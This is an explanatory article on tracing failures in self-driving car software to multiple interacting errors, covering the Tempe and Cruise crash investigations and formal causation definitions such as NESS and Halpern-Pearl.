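# Root cause analysis when several errors in a learned system combine to cause one failure

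## What does it mean for a failure to have several interacting causes?

Root cause analysis is the search for why a system failed, usually to prevent the same failure from happening again. The search is easy when one broken part caused the failure, but harder when several parts each went somewhat wrong and the failure would not have happened without all of these errors. Self-driving cars are a good example because their software passes work from part to part, and many of the parts learned their behaviour from data.

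In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h along a city street at dusk when a man on a mobility scooter rolls off the kerb ahead. The software detects him in good time but mislabels him as a pedestrian. Its forecasting routine for pedestrians assumes that people near a kerb will wait, so it predicts that he will stop. He keeps moving, and the software starts to brake half a second later than its design requires. The car travels between five and six metres in that half second. Hard braking would stop it in about nine metres, but only seven remain, so it hits the scooter at roughly 18 km/h.

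Suppose engineers then find that a correct label would have triggered a different forecasting routine, which would have predicted the man's path correctly. They also find that a correct forecast would have slowed the car early, and that prompt braking would have stopped it short of the scooter despite the other two errors. No single error would have caused the collision on its own, and correcting any one of them would have prevented it.

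### How the software divides the work

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design for a self-driving car as a sequence of separate modules. Perception uses raw data from the cameras and other sensors to produce a list of objects, with a class, position and velocity for each, and to identify the areas where the car can drive. Prediction uses that list to forecast each road user's path over the next several seconds. Planning uses the objects and forecasts to choose the car's own path and speed. Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Localisation runs alongside these modules and estimates the car's position so that they can place it on the road.

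The modules exchange these outputs in a great many messages. In Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, each module usually runs at least ten times a second and some run a hundred times, according to *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024). One planning message can hold more than a thousand numbers.

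The boundaries between modules are partly a matter of convention. Wan and colleagues group prediction with sensing, while *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, localisation, planning and control as the key modules, with no separate entry for prediction. A finding that "prediction was wrong" therefore depends a little on how the investigator divides the system into modules.

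Driving is also a closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. Shaw and colleagues note that a module may run hundreds or thousands of times in a single test drive while its outputs keep influencing what the sensors pick up. If the car had labeled the scooter correctly a second earlier, it would have slowed down, and every later camera frame would have shown the man from a different distance and angle. Some of the later errors might not have occurred, and new ones might have appeared. An investigator therefore can't treat the errors in a crash recording as independent, because the early ones helped create the situation in which the late ones occurred.

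The loop is a particular problem for systems that learn by imitating human drivers. A small departure from the human driver's path can put such a system in situations that are rare in its training data, where it is more likely to err again. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these errors can compound until the car leaves its route or collides.

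### Error, failure, cause and blame

Engineers have had terms for some of this since at least 2004, when *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out a vocabulary for computing systems in general. A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which means that somebody has to infer it and can't simply read it from a log.

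Many errors never become failures. The system may have spare capacity, planned or not, that absorbs them, or it may overwrite the wrong value before using it. The right term also depends on which module is being described, so a wrong label is a failure of the perception module and an external fault for the prediction module that receives it. For a car, it is simplest to use "failure" for what the whole vehicle does, such as hitting someone, and "error" for a wrong output from one part.

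It can be hard to decide whether a learned component's output is wrong. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the example of tax software in which one component computes income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the deductions component is not at fault, because it handled its input correctly. That judgment requires a specification, which states the correct output for any given input. Learned components have no such specification. Their builders expect some wrong answers and judge the components by how often they are right. In the case of the scooter rider, if the list of permitted labels has no entry for mobility scooters, "pedestrian" may be the best label available, and the error then lies with whoever drew up the list.

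A cause, roughly, is something without which the failure would not have happened. That is the but-for test, and it needs refinement once several errors are present. Blame adds a judgement that some person or organisation ought to have acted differently. A module can cause a crash, but only people and companies can answer for one. (Engineers do talk of "assigning blame" to components, by which they mean finding the cause.)

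The two ideas are hard to separate in practice. *Cause and Norm* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, argues that people's understanding of norms shapes their causal judgements. On that view, most people will see braking later than the design requires as *the* cause of the scooter collision and a labelling mistake of a kind everyone knew would happen occasionally as background, even though the collision depended on both in the same way.

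### What the investigation is for

An engineer choosing a repair wants the one that improves the system most for the effort it takes, which may not be a fix to the earliest or most obvious error. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) measured the effects of different repairs on an image-captioning system with three learned parts. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model built sentences from those words, and a ranker chose the best sentence. Paid online workers corrected each part's output, and the researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output.

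| Part corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Money was better spent on improving the ranker than the detector, even though the detector came first in the pipeline and its mistakes affected every later stage. The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more.

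The location of a fix does not show how far the cause extends. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software in which failures often spanned several communicating components even when the fix was in a single file.

Someone who wants to prevent a wider class of failures will look past the individual modules. In the scooter case, the useful finding might be the missing label, or the lack of any rule that the car should slow down when a label is uncertain. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also focuses on prevention. It provides for inspectors whose main task is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from automated vehicles, and states that "It is no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability".

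Liability is a question about people and firms. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide to the statute by the law firm CMS, the Act creates new legal entities that are responsible for how an automated vehicle drives, and gives drivers immunity from criminal liability for the way it drives while its automated features are on. If one company supplied all the software, a court may have little reason to care whether perception or planning was at fault. But who is held responsible for the crash could depend on whether the automated features were on, which is a minor detail for the engineer. Possible causes can also lie outside the car. One issue in *Roads and Traffic Authority v Royal*, a 2008 High Court of Australia case about an ordinary collision, was whether the design of the intersection had been a cause.

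The same facts can serve all these purposes. APIL, a British association of personal injury lawyers, supports no-blame investigations of automated vehicles but wants their factual findings to be available in civil claims. A record of which label the software produced, and when, is as useful to a court as to an engineer. A statement that "the cause was late braking" is less useful for other purposes, because someone has already chosen that cause with one purpose in mind.

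### Four ways for errors to combine

In the simplest pattern, one module makes an error and the modules after it respond correctly to the wrong input. For example, the perception module classifies a red light as green, the planning module decides to drive on, and the car enters the junction on red. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a misclassified traffic light as its example of how a small mistake can end in a collision.

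*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real causal chain in Apollo. A car came up behind a nearly stationary vehicle and stayed there, although it had room to overtake. A badly written filter in the prediction module had thrown out valid forecasts for nearby vehicles, and the software then settled on a wrong forecast in which the vehicle ahead might get in the way. To an observer, the failure looked like overly cautious planning, but the bug was one condition in that module, which has more than 29,000 lines.

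To trace such cases, Zheng and colleagues' diagnostic tool classifies each suspicious behaviour as a source fault, a propagated effect, a compensatory response or an incidental anomaly. These categories are sensible, but the procedure ends by identifying one suspected module, which suits a chain much better than the scooter collision.

The scooter collision had joint causes, which are errors that produce a failure only together, so that correcting any one prevents it. The car hit the man because a wrong label, a wrong forecast and late braking coincided. Each of three engineering teams could truthfully say that its own error was harmless by itself and that fixing it would have prevented the collision. Crediting each fix with the whole benefit would therefore count one prevented collision three times.

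With redundant causes, each error is enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one doesn't prevent it. Suppose perception misses a stopped lorry on a drive when a separate control error would have lost any braking command anyway. The car still crashes if an investigator corrects only perception or only control, and the investigator could easily conclude, wrongly, from the two trials that neither error contributed. Nushi and colleagues warn of the same problem in systems whose components are "entangled", where fixing either of two parts alone may achieve nothing but fixing both brings a large improvement.

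In masking, one part hides or compensates for another's error, so correcting one part can make the whole system worse. Suppose a car's perception system places every obstacle a metre nearer than it is, and its planner leaves a metre too little room. The two errors cancel and the car stops safely. If someone corrects only the perception error, the car will stop a metre too close to obstacles.

Nushi and colleagues found a real example when a system captioned a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector had wrongly included "computer" in its word list, and the caption read "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Correcting the list led to a worse caption, about a person in glasses holding the bear. The language model had assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and added a person to wear them.

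Averages can hide these interactions. In the captioning experiment, the separate corrections raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total. Making all the corrections together raised it by 29.1. Judging by these totals, the parts hardly interact, but individual images such as the teddy bear show strong interactions. A crash investigator has a single case to explain and so cannot rely on the average.

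A real failure may combine these patterns, and its errors may be connected. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults from related ones, which share a cause. For example, dusk could make both the scooter's label and its estimated speed wrong.

### From a collision back to a module

In the simulated tests of Wan and colleagues, the software identifies collisions from positions alone. It draws a box around the car and a box around every other object, and it records a violation if the distance between the car's box and any other ever falls below a set minimum. This calculation doesn't use any module's output, so a missed pedestrian, a wrong forecast, an aggressive plan and a botched steering command can all produce the same recorded violation. A drive without a violation is also poor evidence that every module was right, since one error may have masked another.

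Developers of ordinary software often have more clues to the cause of a failure. A program may halt at the point of failure, or failing tests may run lines of code that passing tests skip, which debugging tools can then rank as likely causes. Shaw and colleagues explain that these clues are of little help with driving, because a failed test drive rarely halts the software and most modules run in every drive, whether it passes or fails.

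Recordings of the messages between modules narrow down the possible causes of a failure but don't settle which were responsible. Wan and colleagues use the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an example. They point out that a recording can show that a forecast was wrong without showing whether the error began in prediction or came from a misclassification upstream. It can also leave open whether planning should have handled the error in either case.

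Tracing an error to one part of a system is easier when people can read what the parts pass to each other. In a modular system, engineers build the parts separately, and people can inspect the outputs passed between them. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on a combined perception and forecasting model, lists clearer error attribution among the arguments for modular designs. It objects that errors accumulate from stage to stage and that the interfaces usually pass on only a few selected quantities, such as position and velocity. Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path. The earliest kind went straight from camera image to steering command, with no readable step between. Many current ones keep structured outputs along the way, as Guan and colleagues stress, but training shapes those outputs to serve the final plan. Shaw and colleagues left end-to-end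 systems out of their review of debugging methods, partly because many of the methods assume access to internal modules.

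## What did investigators find when real crashes had several causes?

The public record is unusually detailed for two crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. Both cars had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, so investigators could read the labels and forecasts the software produced from moment to moment. The recorded facts are mostly clear, but deciding which of them to call the cause took judgement.

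### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself at about 70 km/h while an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

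The software forecast an object's path from its label and its tracking history, which listed the places where the sensors had already detected it. The software used the label to assign the object a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk or to objects labelled "other", which it treated as stationary.

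| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
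| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the evidence that the woman was moving sideways across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the forecast was still wrong because the software forecast that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian. A steady pedestrian label might have helped even if the software assigned her no goal, because it could then have used her observed speed to forecast that she would cross.

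The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, attributes both the wrong label and the wrong forecast to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. That explains the forecast better than the label, because the software labeled an object before assigning it a goal. It remains unclear why the perception system kept changing its label for a woman with a bicycle.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. It registered an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when there was no longer room to do so. Uber had defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. Registering an emergency started a one-second pause, which Uber called action suppression. During the pause, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added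 the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began.

When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, another rule allowed hard braking only if the software could avoid the collision altogether within its braking limits. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The car had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the pause and the braking limits had worked as Uber intended.

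These braking rules also interacted, so removing the pause would have achieved little without also allowing faster braking, and vice versa. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, because the braking force would still have been building up. Braking at once with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have cut it to about 37 km/h.

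### What would have prevented the Tempe crash?

The Volvo had its own factory-installed emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

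Volvo was testing its own product, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the value of earlier braking than about whether Volvo's sensors would have detected her at night.

Uber also ran a simulation after NTSB investigators asked how its later changes would have affected the outcome. This was a counterfactual rerun, in which engineers repeat a failed situation with something changed. By September 2018, the software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second pause, raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s² per second, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision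 less severe. According to Uber, the new version would have labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking in time to prevent the crash.

The rerun included all of these changes and others. If the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, the new emergency rules may not have affected the result. The improvement could have come mostly from the correct label, the retained history, the new goal or some combination.

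Uber also made changes that the rerun could not test. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put two employees in each car, installed a camera that checked whether the driver was watching the road, and limited its cars to 40 km/h.

The NTSB answered one more what-if question in its findings, concluding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. Its findings leave some narrower questions open:

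- Would the old software have avoided her if it had kept her tracking history but changed nothing else?
- Would a goal for people crossing away from crosswalks have been enough, given that the software never labelled her a pedestrian?
- Would the right label have been enough, without any change to prediction or braking?

To answer these, Uber would have had to rerun the crash with one change at a time, and then with the changes in combination.

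### Why the NTSB named the operator

After investigating an accident, the NTSB issues a formal statement of probable cause, which can also list contributing factors, along with a longer list of findings and a set of recommendations. In the Tempe case, it determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".

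The statement then lists three contributing failings by Uber's self-driving division: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as further factors.

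The evidence against the operator was strong. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and in-car video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it, so she missed almost all the time when the software was mislabelling the woman.

The operator's inattention and the software's errors look like joint causes under the but-for test, because either an attentive operator or better software would probably have prevented the crash. Yet the investigators named only the operator in the probable cause, and their full statement doesn't mention the changing labels, the lost history or the braking pause.

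The findings help to explain this choice. The NTSB reasoned that Uber's system was still in development and everyone expected it to fail sometimes, so the danger depended on the safeguards around it. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and, in the autumn of 2017, had gone from two employees per car to one. These changes left one person as the main safeguard. On this view, the cause was the failure to guard against the software's expected mistakes. This fits the argument of *Cause and Norm* that people tend to pick out as the cause whatever departed from a norm.

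The investigators' conclusions do include the software, but indirectly. They found that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its system's known limitations, including its inability to label the woman correctly and predict her path. In the statement of probable cause, they described this as a failure of risk assessment.

The NTSB's job is to recommend improvements, not to assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In this case it asked Uber to complete a safety management system and asked regulators to scrutinise road tests more closely. It made no recommendation about the code, much of which Uber had already changed. The order of causes in its statement does not show how much each one contributed, and an engineer looking for something to repair would learn more from the timeline.

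### San Francisco: why the car moved again

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

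Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. It filed a redacted copy of the analysis with California's utilities regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a centre that studies law and technology, noted that the redactions are heavy and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise, so its analysis is detailed but not fully independent.

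The car had tracked the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, but only intermittently afterwards. By the time she was lying in front of the car, its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The collision software worked out the point of impact from the most recent tracking data, which put her beside the car, so it recorded a side impact although the car had hit her head-on.

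Because of that mistake, the car tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying put. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled in its digital map, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car moved off at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle.

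Exponent wrote that the interactions were too complex to assign a single root cause to the whole incident, so it divided the incident into stages. For the first impact, it named the Nissan's collision with the woman as the cause and the Cruise car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. For the dragging, it ranked the errors as follows.

| Error | Role in the dragging, according to Exponent |
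|---|---|
| Recording a frontal impact as a side impact | Root cause |
| Inaccurate tracking of the woman's position | Contributing factor, partly because it led to the side-impact error |
| Mislabelled lane edge in the map | Contributing factor |
| Intermittent classification of her as a pedestrian | Not a factor, because the software responded in the same way to any collision with something other than a vehicle |

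Exponent included the failure to locate her under the car in the second of these factors, but it did not separately rank the failure to track her legs.

The tracking error led to the side-impact error, while the map error arose separately. According to Exponent's description, with a correct map the software would have recognized that the car had already reached an acceptable stopping place. If so, correcting either the map or the impact type would have prevented the dragging, so the but-for test gives no reason to call one error the root cause and the other a contributing factor.

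The ranking may still make practical sense, because a bad map label affects one stretch of road, while the collision software could make the same mistake anywhere. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that mapping errors are inevitable and that a system has to cope with them.

Other accounts of the same analysis changed the emphasis. Cruise wrote in its public summary that the map error contributed to the movement but was "not a leading cause". Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* listed the errors in locating the woman, the impact and the car without ranking them. It also described the last as an error about where the car was, although Exponent had traced it to the map.

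### One defect in the recall

The recall addressed only one of these errors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November and covering 950 vehicles, located the defect in the collision detection software and did not mention the map. Cruise reported that an update to that software would have kept the car still on 2 October. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving.

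If the errors were joint causes, correcting one was enough to prevent a repeat of the same event. But the recall report doesn't show that Cruise had corrected the others, which could combine with different errors in a later crash.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The closing summary repeats Cruise's description of the defect without adding its own breakdown of the causes.

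### Could the Cruise car have avoided her?

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that same moment, so a car that responded only once she landed would have had to brake instantly to avoid her. The car commanded braking and steering only 0.25 seconds before impact, which reduced its speed by less than 1 km/h.

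The car could have reacted earlier, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. That collision came 2.9 seconds before the second impact, which left about two seconds to decide to brake. But Exponent told Cruise that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, and Exponent's published conclusions do not explain the difference.

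Koopman objects that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison. When the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was still crossing its lane, Exponent accepted the software's high-confidence forecast that she would be out of the way in time. But when it asked whether the car could have avoided hitting her, it compared the car with a human driver, who would typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to brake. A human driver would probably have hit her too, but that doesn't show what a computer with continuous sensor data should have been able to do. Exponent did concede that an alert human would not have driven on after the impact without investigating.

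Koopman also points to possible causes that Exponent left out of its ranking. The car moved off without waiting for Cruise's remote staff, who were still connecting to it as it dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise had removed the human safety driver who might have stopped it. Exponent's assignment excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture, so Exponent could hardly have named a failing in them as the root cause.

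The investigators concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but that the car could have avoided it by braking 0.78 seconds beforehand. According to Cruise, the updated collision software would have prevented the dragging. Exponent said it had not determined how much braking slightly later would have reduced the impact's severity. Its conclusions also leave open whether a correct map alone would have kept the car still, and whether the car would have stopped sooner if it had tracked the woman's legs.

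### Two federal cases from 2026

In July 2026 the NTSB reported on a Tesla that had crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Condon (2026) writes in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that investigators concluded the driver had overridden the self-driving software by pressing the accelerator hard, which points to one human action rather than several technical errors.

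In August, NHTSA received a recall covering 223 vehicles that used Avride's automated driving software. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. This summary describes the cars' driving errors but doesn't separate errors in perception from errors in prediction or planning.

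## When does one error count as a cause if others were present?

Exponent called one of the Cruise car's errors the root cause and others contributing factors, although the but-for test didn't justify that ranking. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to improve on that test. Their definitions concern actual causation, which is about what caused a particular event, such as a crash on a given night. They don't cover general claims, such as that darkness makes detection errors more common.

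Two simple hypothetical cases can test the definitions. In the scooter collision, a wrong label caused a wrong forecast, and the car hit the man because of that forecast and late braking. In the lorry crash, perception missed a stopped lorry, but even if it had detected the lorry, a control fault would have lost the braking command.

### The but-for test

*Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) describes the but-for test as the usual test in law and philosophy. Under this test, every joint cause counts as a cause, including all three errors in the scooter collision.

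The test does not count redundant causes as causes. Taken literally, it implies that neither error caused the lorry crash. Wright and Puppe give the example of two fires that merge and destroy a house, where either fire alone would have destroyed it.

The but-for test also fails when one potential cause pre-empts another. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, but under the but-for test neither throw counts as a cause.

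It can also be unclear what should replace the error. Wright and Puppe ask how fast a speeding driver would otherwise have been going, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. Lawyers usually change only the condition in question. Changing only the scooter rider's label still leaves a choice, because "mobility scooter" and "unknown object" might both be acceptable labels but lead to different forecasts.

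### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker requirement, which Richard Wright developed into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held, and that set was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been without the event. An outcome can have more than one such set.

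In the scooter case, the wrong forecast and the late braking form a sufficient set, and neither is enough alone, so the test counts both as causes. It also counts the wrong label, because the label led to the forecast. In the lorry case, the missed lorry and the control fault belong to different sufficient sets, so the test counts both as causes.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. But it has trouble with pre-emption. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright answers that the poison was not a cause, because its sufficient set must include Pamela's being alive when it takes effect, and she wasn't. Halpern objects that the poison and the drinking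 already guarantee her death, since either she is alive when the poison takes effect and it kills her, or she is already dead.

The control fault in the lorry case raises the same problem. It seems wrong to call it a cause, because the software never sent a braking command for it to lose. Yet the fault guaranteed that the car would not brake, with or without a command. Whether it counts as a cause depends on what "sufficient" means, and Halpern argues that the NESS test doesn't define the term. Later work has tried to define it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), for example, gives a formal version of Wright's test.

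The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes another objection, that the test relies on generalisations about what leads to what, and there are hardly any reliable ones for human decisions. This is less of a problem for software, which engineers can run again, than for a person such as the Tempe operator. Some lawyers prefer to ask whether an event was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but critics reply that answering this requires already understanding what a cause is.

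### Structural causal models

A structural causal model replaces the vague word "sufficient" with equations. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl divide the variables in such a model into two kinds. Exogenous variables represent background the investigator takes as given, such as the fading light. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the other variables, and only endogenous variables can be causes.

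For the scooter collision, let L, F, B and C equal 1 if the label is wrong, the forecast is wrong, the braking is late and the car hits the man, and 0 if not. The background sets L and B to 1. The other equations are:

- F = L
- C = min(F, B), so that C is 1 only if both F and B are 1

Each equation works like an assignment in a computer program, so changing L changes F but not the reverse. To ask a what-if question, the investigator replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and solves the rest again. Setting B to 0 makes C equal 0 while L and F stay at 1, so prompt braking would have prevented the collision despite the other errors. A counterfactual rerun does the same in a simulator.

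These models normally exclude loops, but a driving system's actions keep changing its inputs. Halpern and Pearl avoid the loop by giving each moment its own variables. An early label can then affect the car's speed, which affects a later label, without any variable affecting itself. This makes the model much larger.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but let the investigator apply it after changing other facts. In their notation, M is the model, u the background, X = x the suspected cause and φ the outcome. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model with that background. Adding [X ← x′] before φ means that φ would be true if X had the value x′. X can be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

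- **AC1:** Both the suspected cause and the outcome actually happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2(a):** For some setting w of some other variables W, changing X would have prevented the outcome. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where ¬ means "not".
- **AC2(b):** If X keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens under those changes. It must also happen if only some of W change, and if any of the remaining variables, Z, keep their actual values z*. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and Z′ of Z.
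- **AC3:** X contains nothing unnecessary. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing could together count as the cause of a fire.

In the lorry case, let P stand for the missed lorry, K for the control fault and C for the crash. Either error is enough to cause a crash, so C = max(P, K). If K were 0, the crash would depend on P, so the missed lorry is a cause. The control fault is a cause by the same reasoning.

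*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened the second condition by letting the investigator hold other variables only at the values they actually had, which makes AC2(b) unnecessary. With K held at 1, correcting P changes nothing, and only correcting both would have prevented the crash. The missed lorry and the control fault are therefore parts of one joint cause, and neither is a cause alone. Halpern considers this an advantage because the definition now distinguishes redundant causes from errors that were each necessary. The drawback is that people would ordinarily call each part a cause.

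Both versions explain why Suzy broke the bottle, but only if the model includes whose rock hit it. A closer look at the lorry case reveals the same structure. Because perception missed the lorry, the software sent no braking command, and the control fault had nothing to lose. Let N mean that the software sent no command and D that the control fault lost one:

- N = P
- D = 1 if K = 1 and N = 0, and otherwise D = 0
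- C = max(N, D)

In the actual crash, N was 1 and D was 0. If the investigator holds D at 0 and corrects P, the crash does not happen, so the missed lorry is a cause. Correcting K does not prevent the crash, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so the control fault is not even part of a cause. The errors looked redundant only because the simpler model left out what happened to the command.

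That verdict explains the crash but is a poor guide to repairs. If engineers improved only perception, the software would send a braking command, but the control fault would lose it and the car would still hit the lorry. They would need to correct both errors, including the one that the definition does not count as a cause.

| Test | Scooter collision | Lorry, simple model | Lorry, detailed model |
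|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | All three errors | Neither error | Neither error |
| NESS | All three errors | Both errors | Missed lorry only, on Wright's reading of "sufficient" |
| Halpern and Pearl | All three errors | Both errors | Missed lorry only |
| Halpern's revision | All three errors | Both, as parts of one cause | Missed lorry only |

The tests give the same result for the scooter, and Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The tests' results differ when correcting one error would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

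No definition has settled when one error among several counts as a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account, and sets out twelve definitions, one of them equivalent to Halpern's revision. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. Halpern's revision is easier to compute, but deciding whether a single event is a cause under it is still NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large model.

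### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extended the original yes/no definition of a cause to a numerical degree of responsibility. The degree is 0 for an error that is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that error.

In the scooter collision, the outcome already depends on each error, so k is 0 and each error has a degree of 1. In the simple lorry model, the crash depends on perception only after the control fault is removed. That is one change, so k is 1 and the missed lorry has a degree of 1/2. The control fault also has a degree of 1/2, for the same reason.

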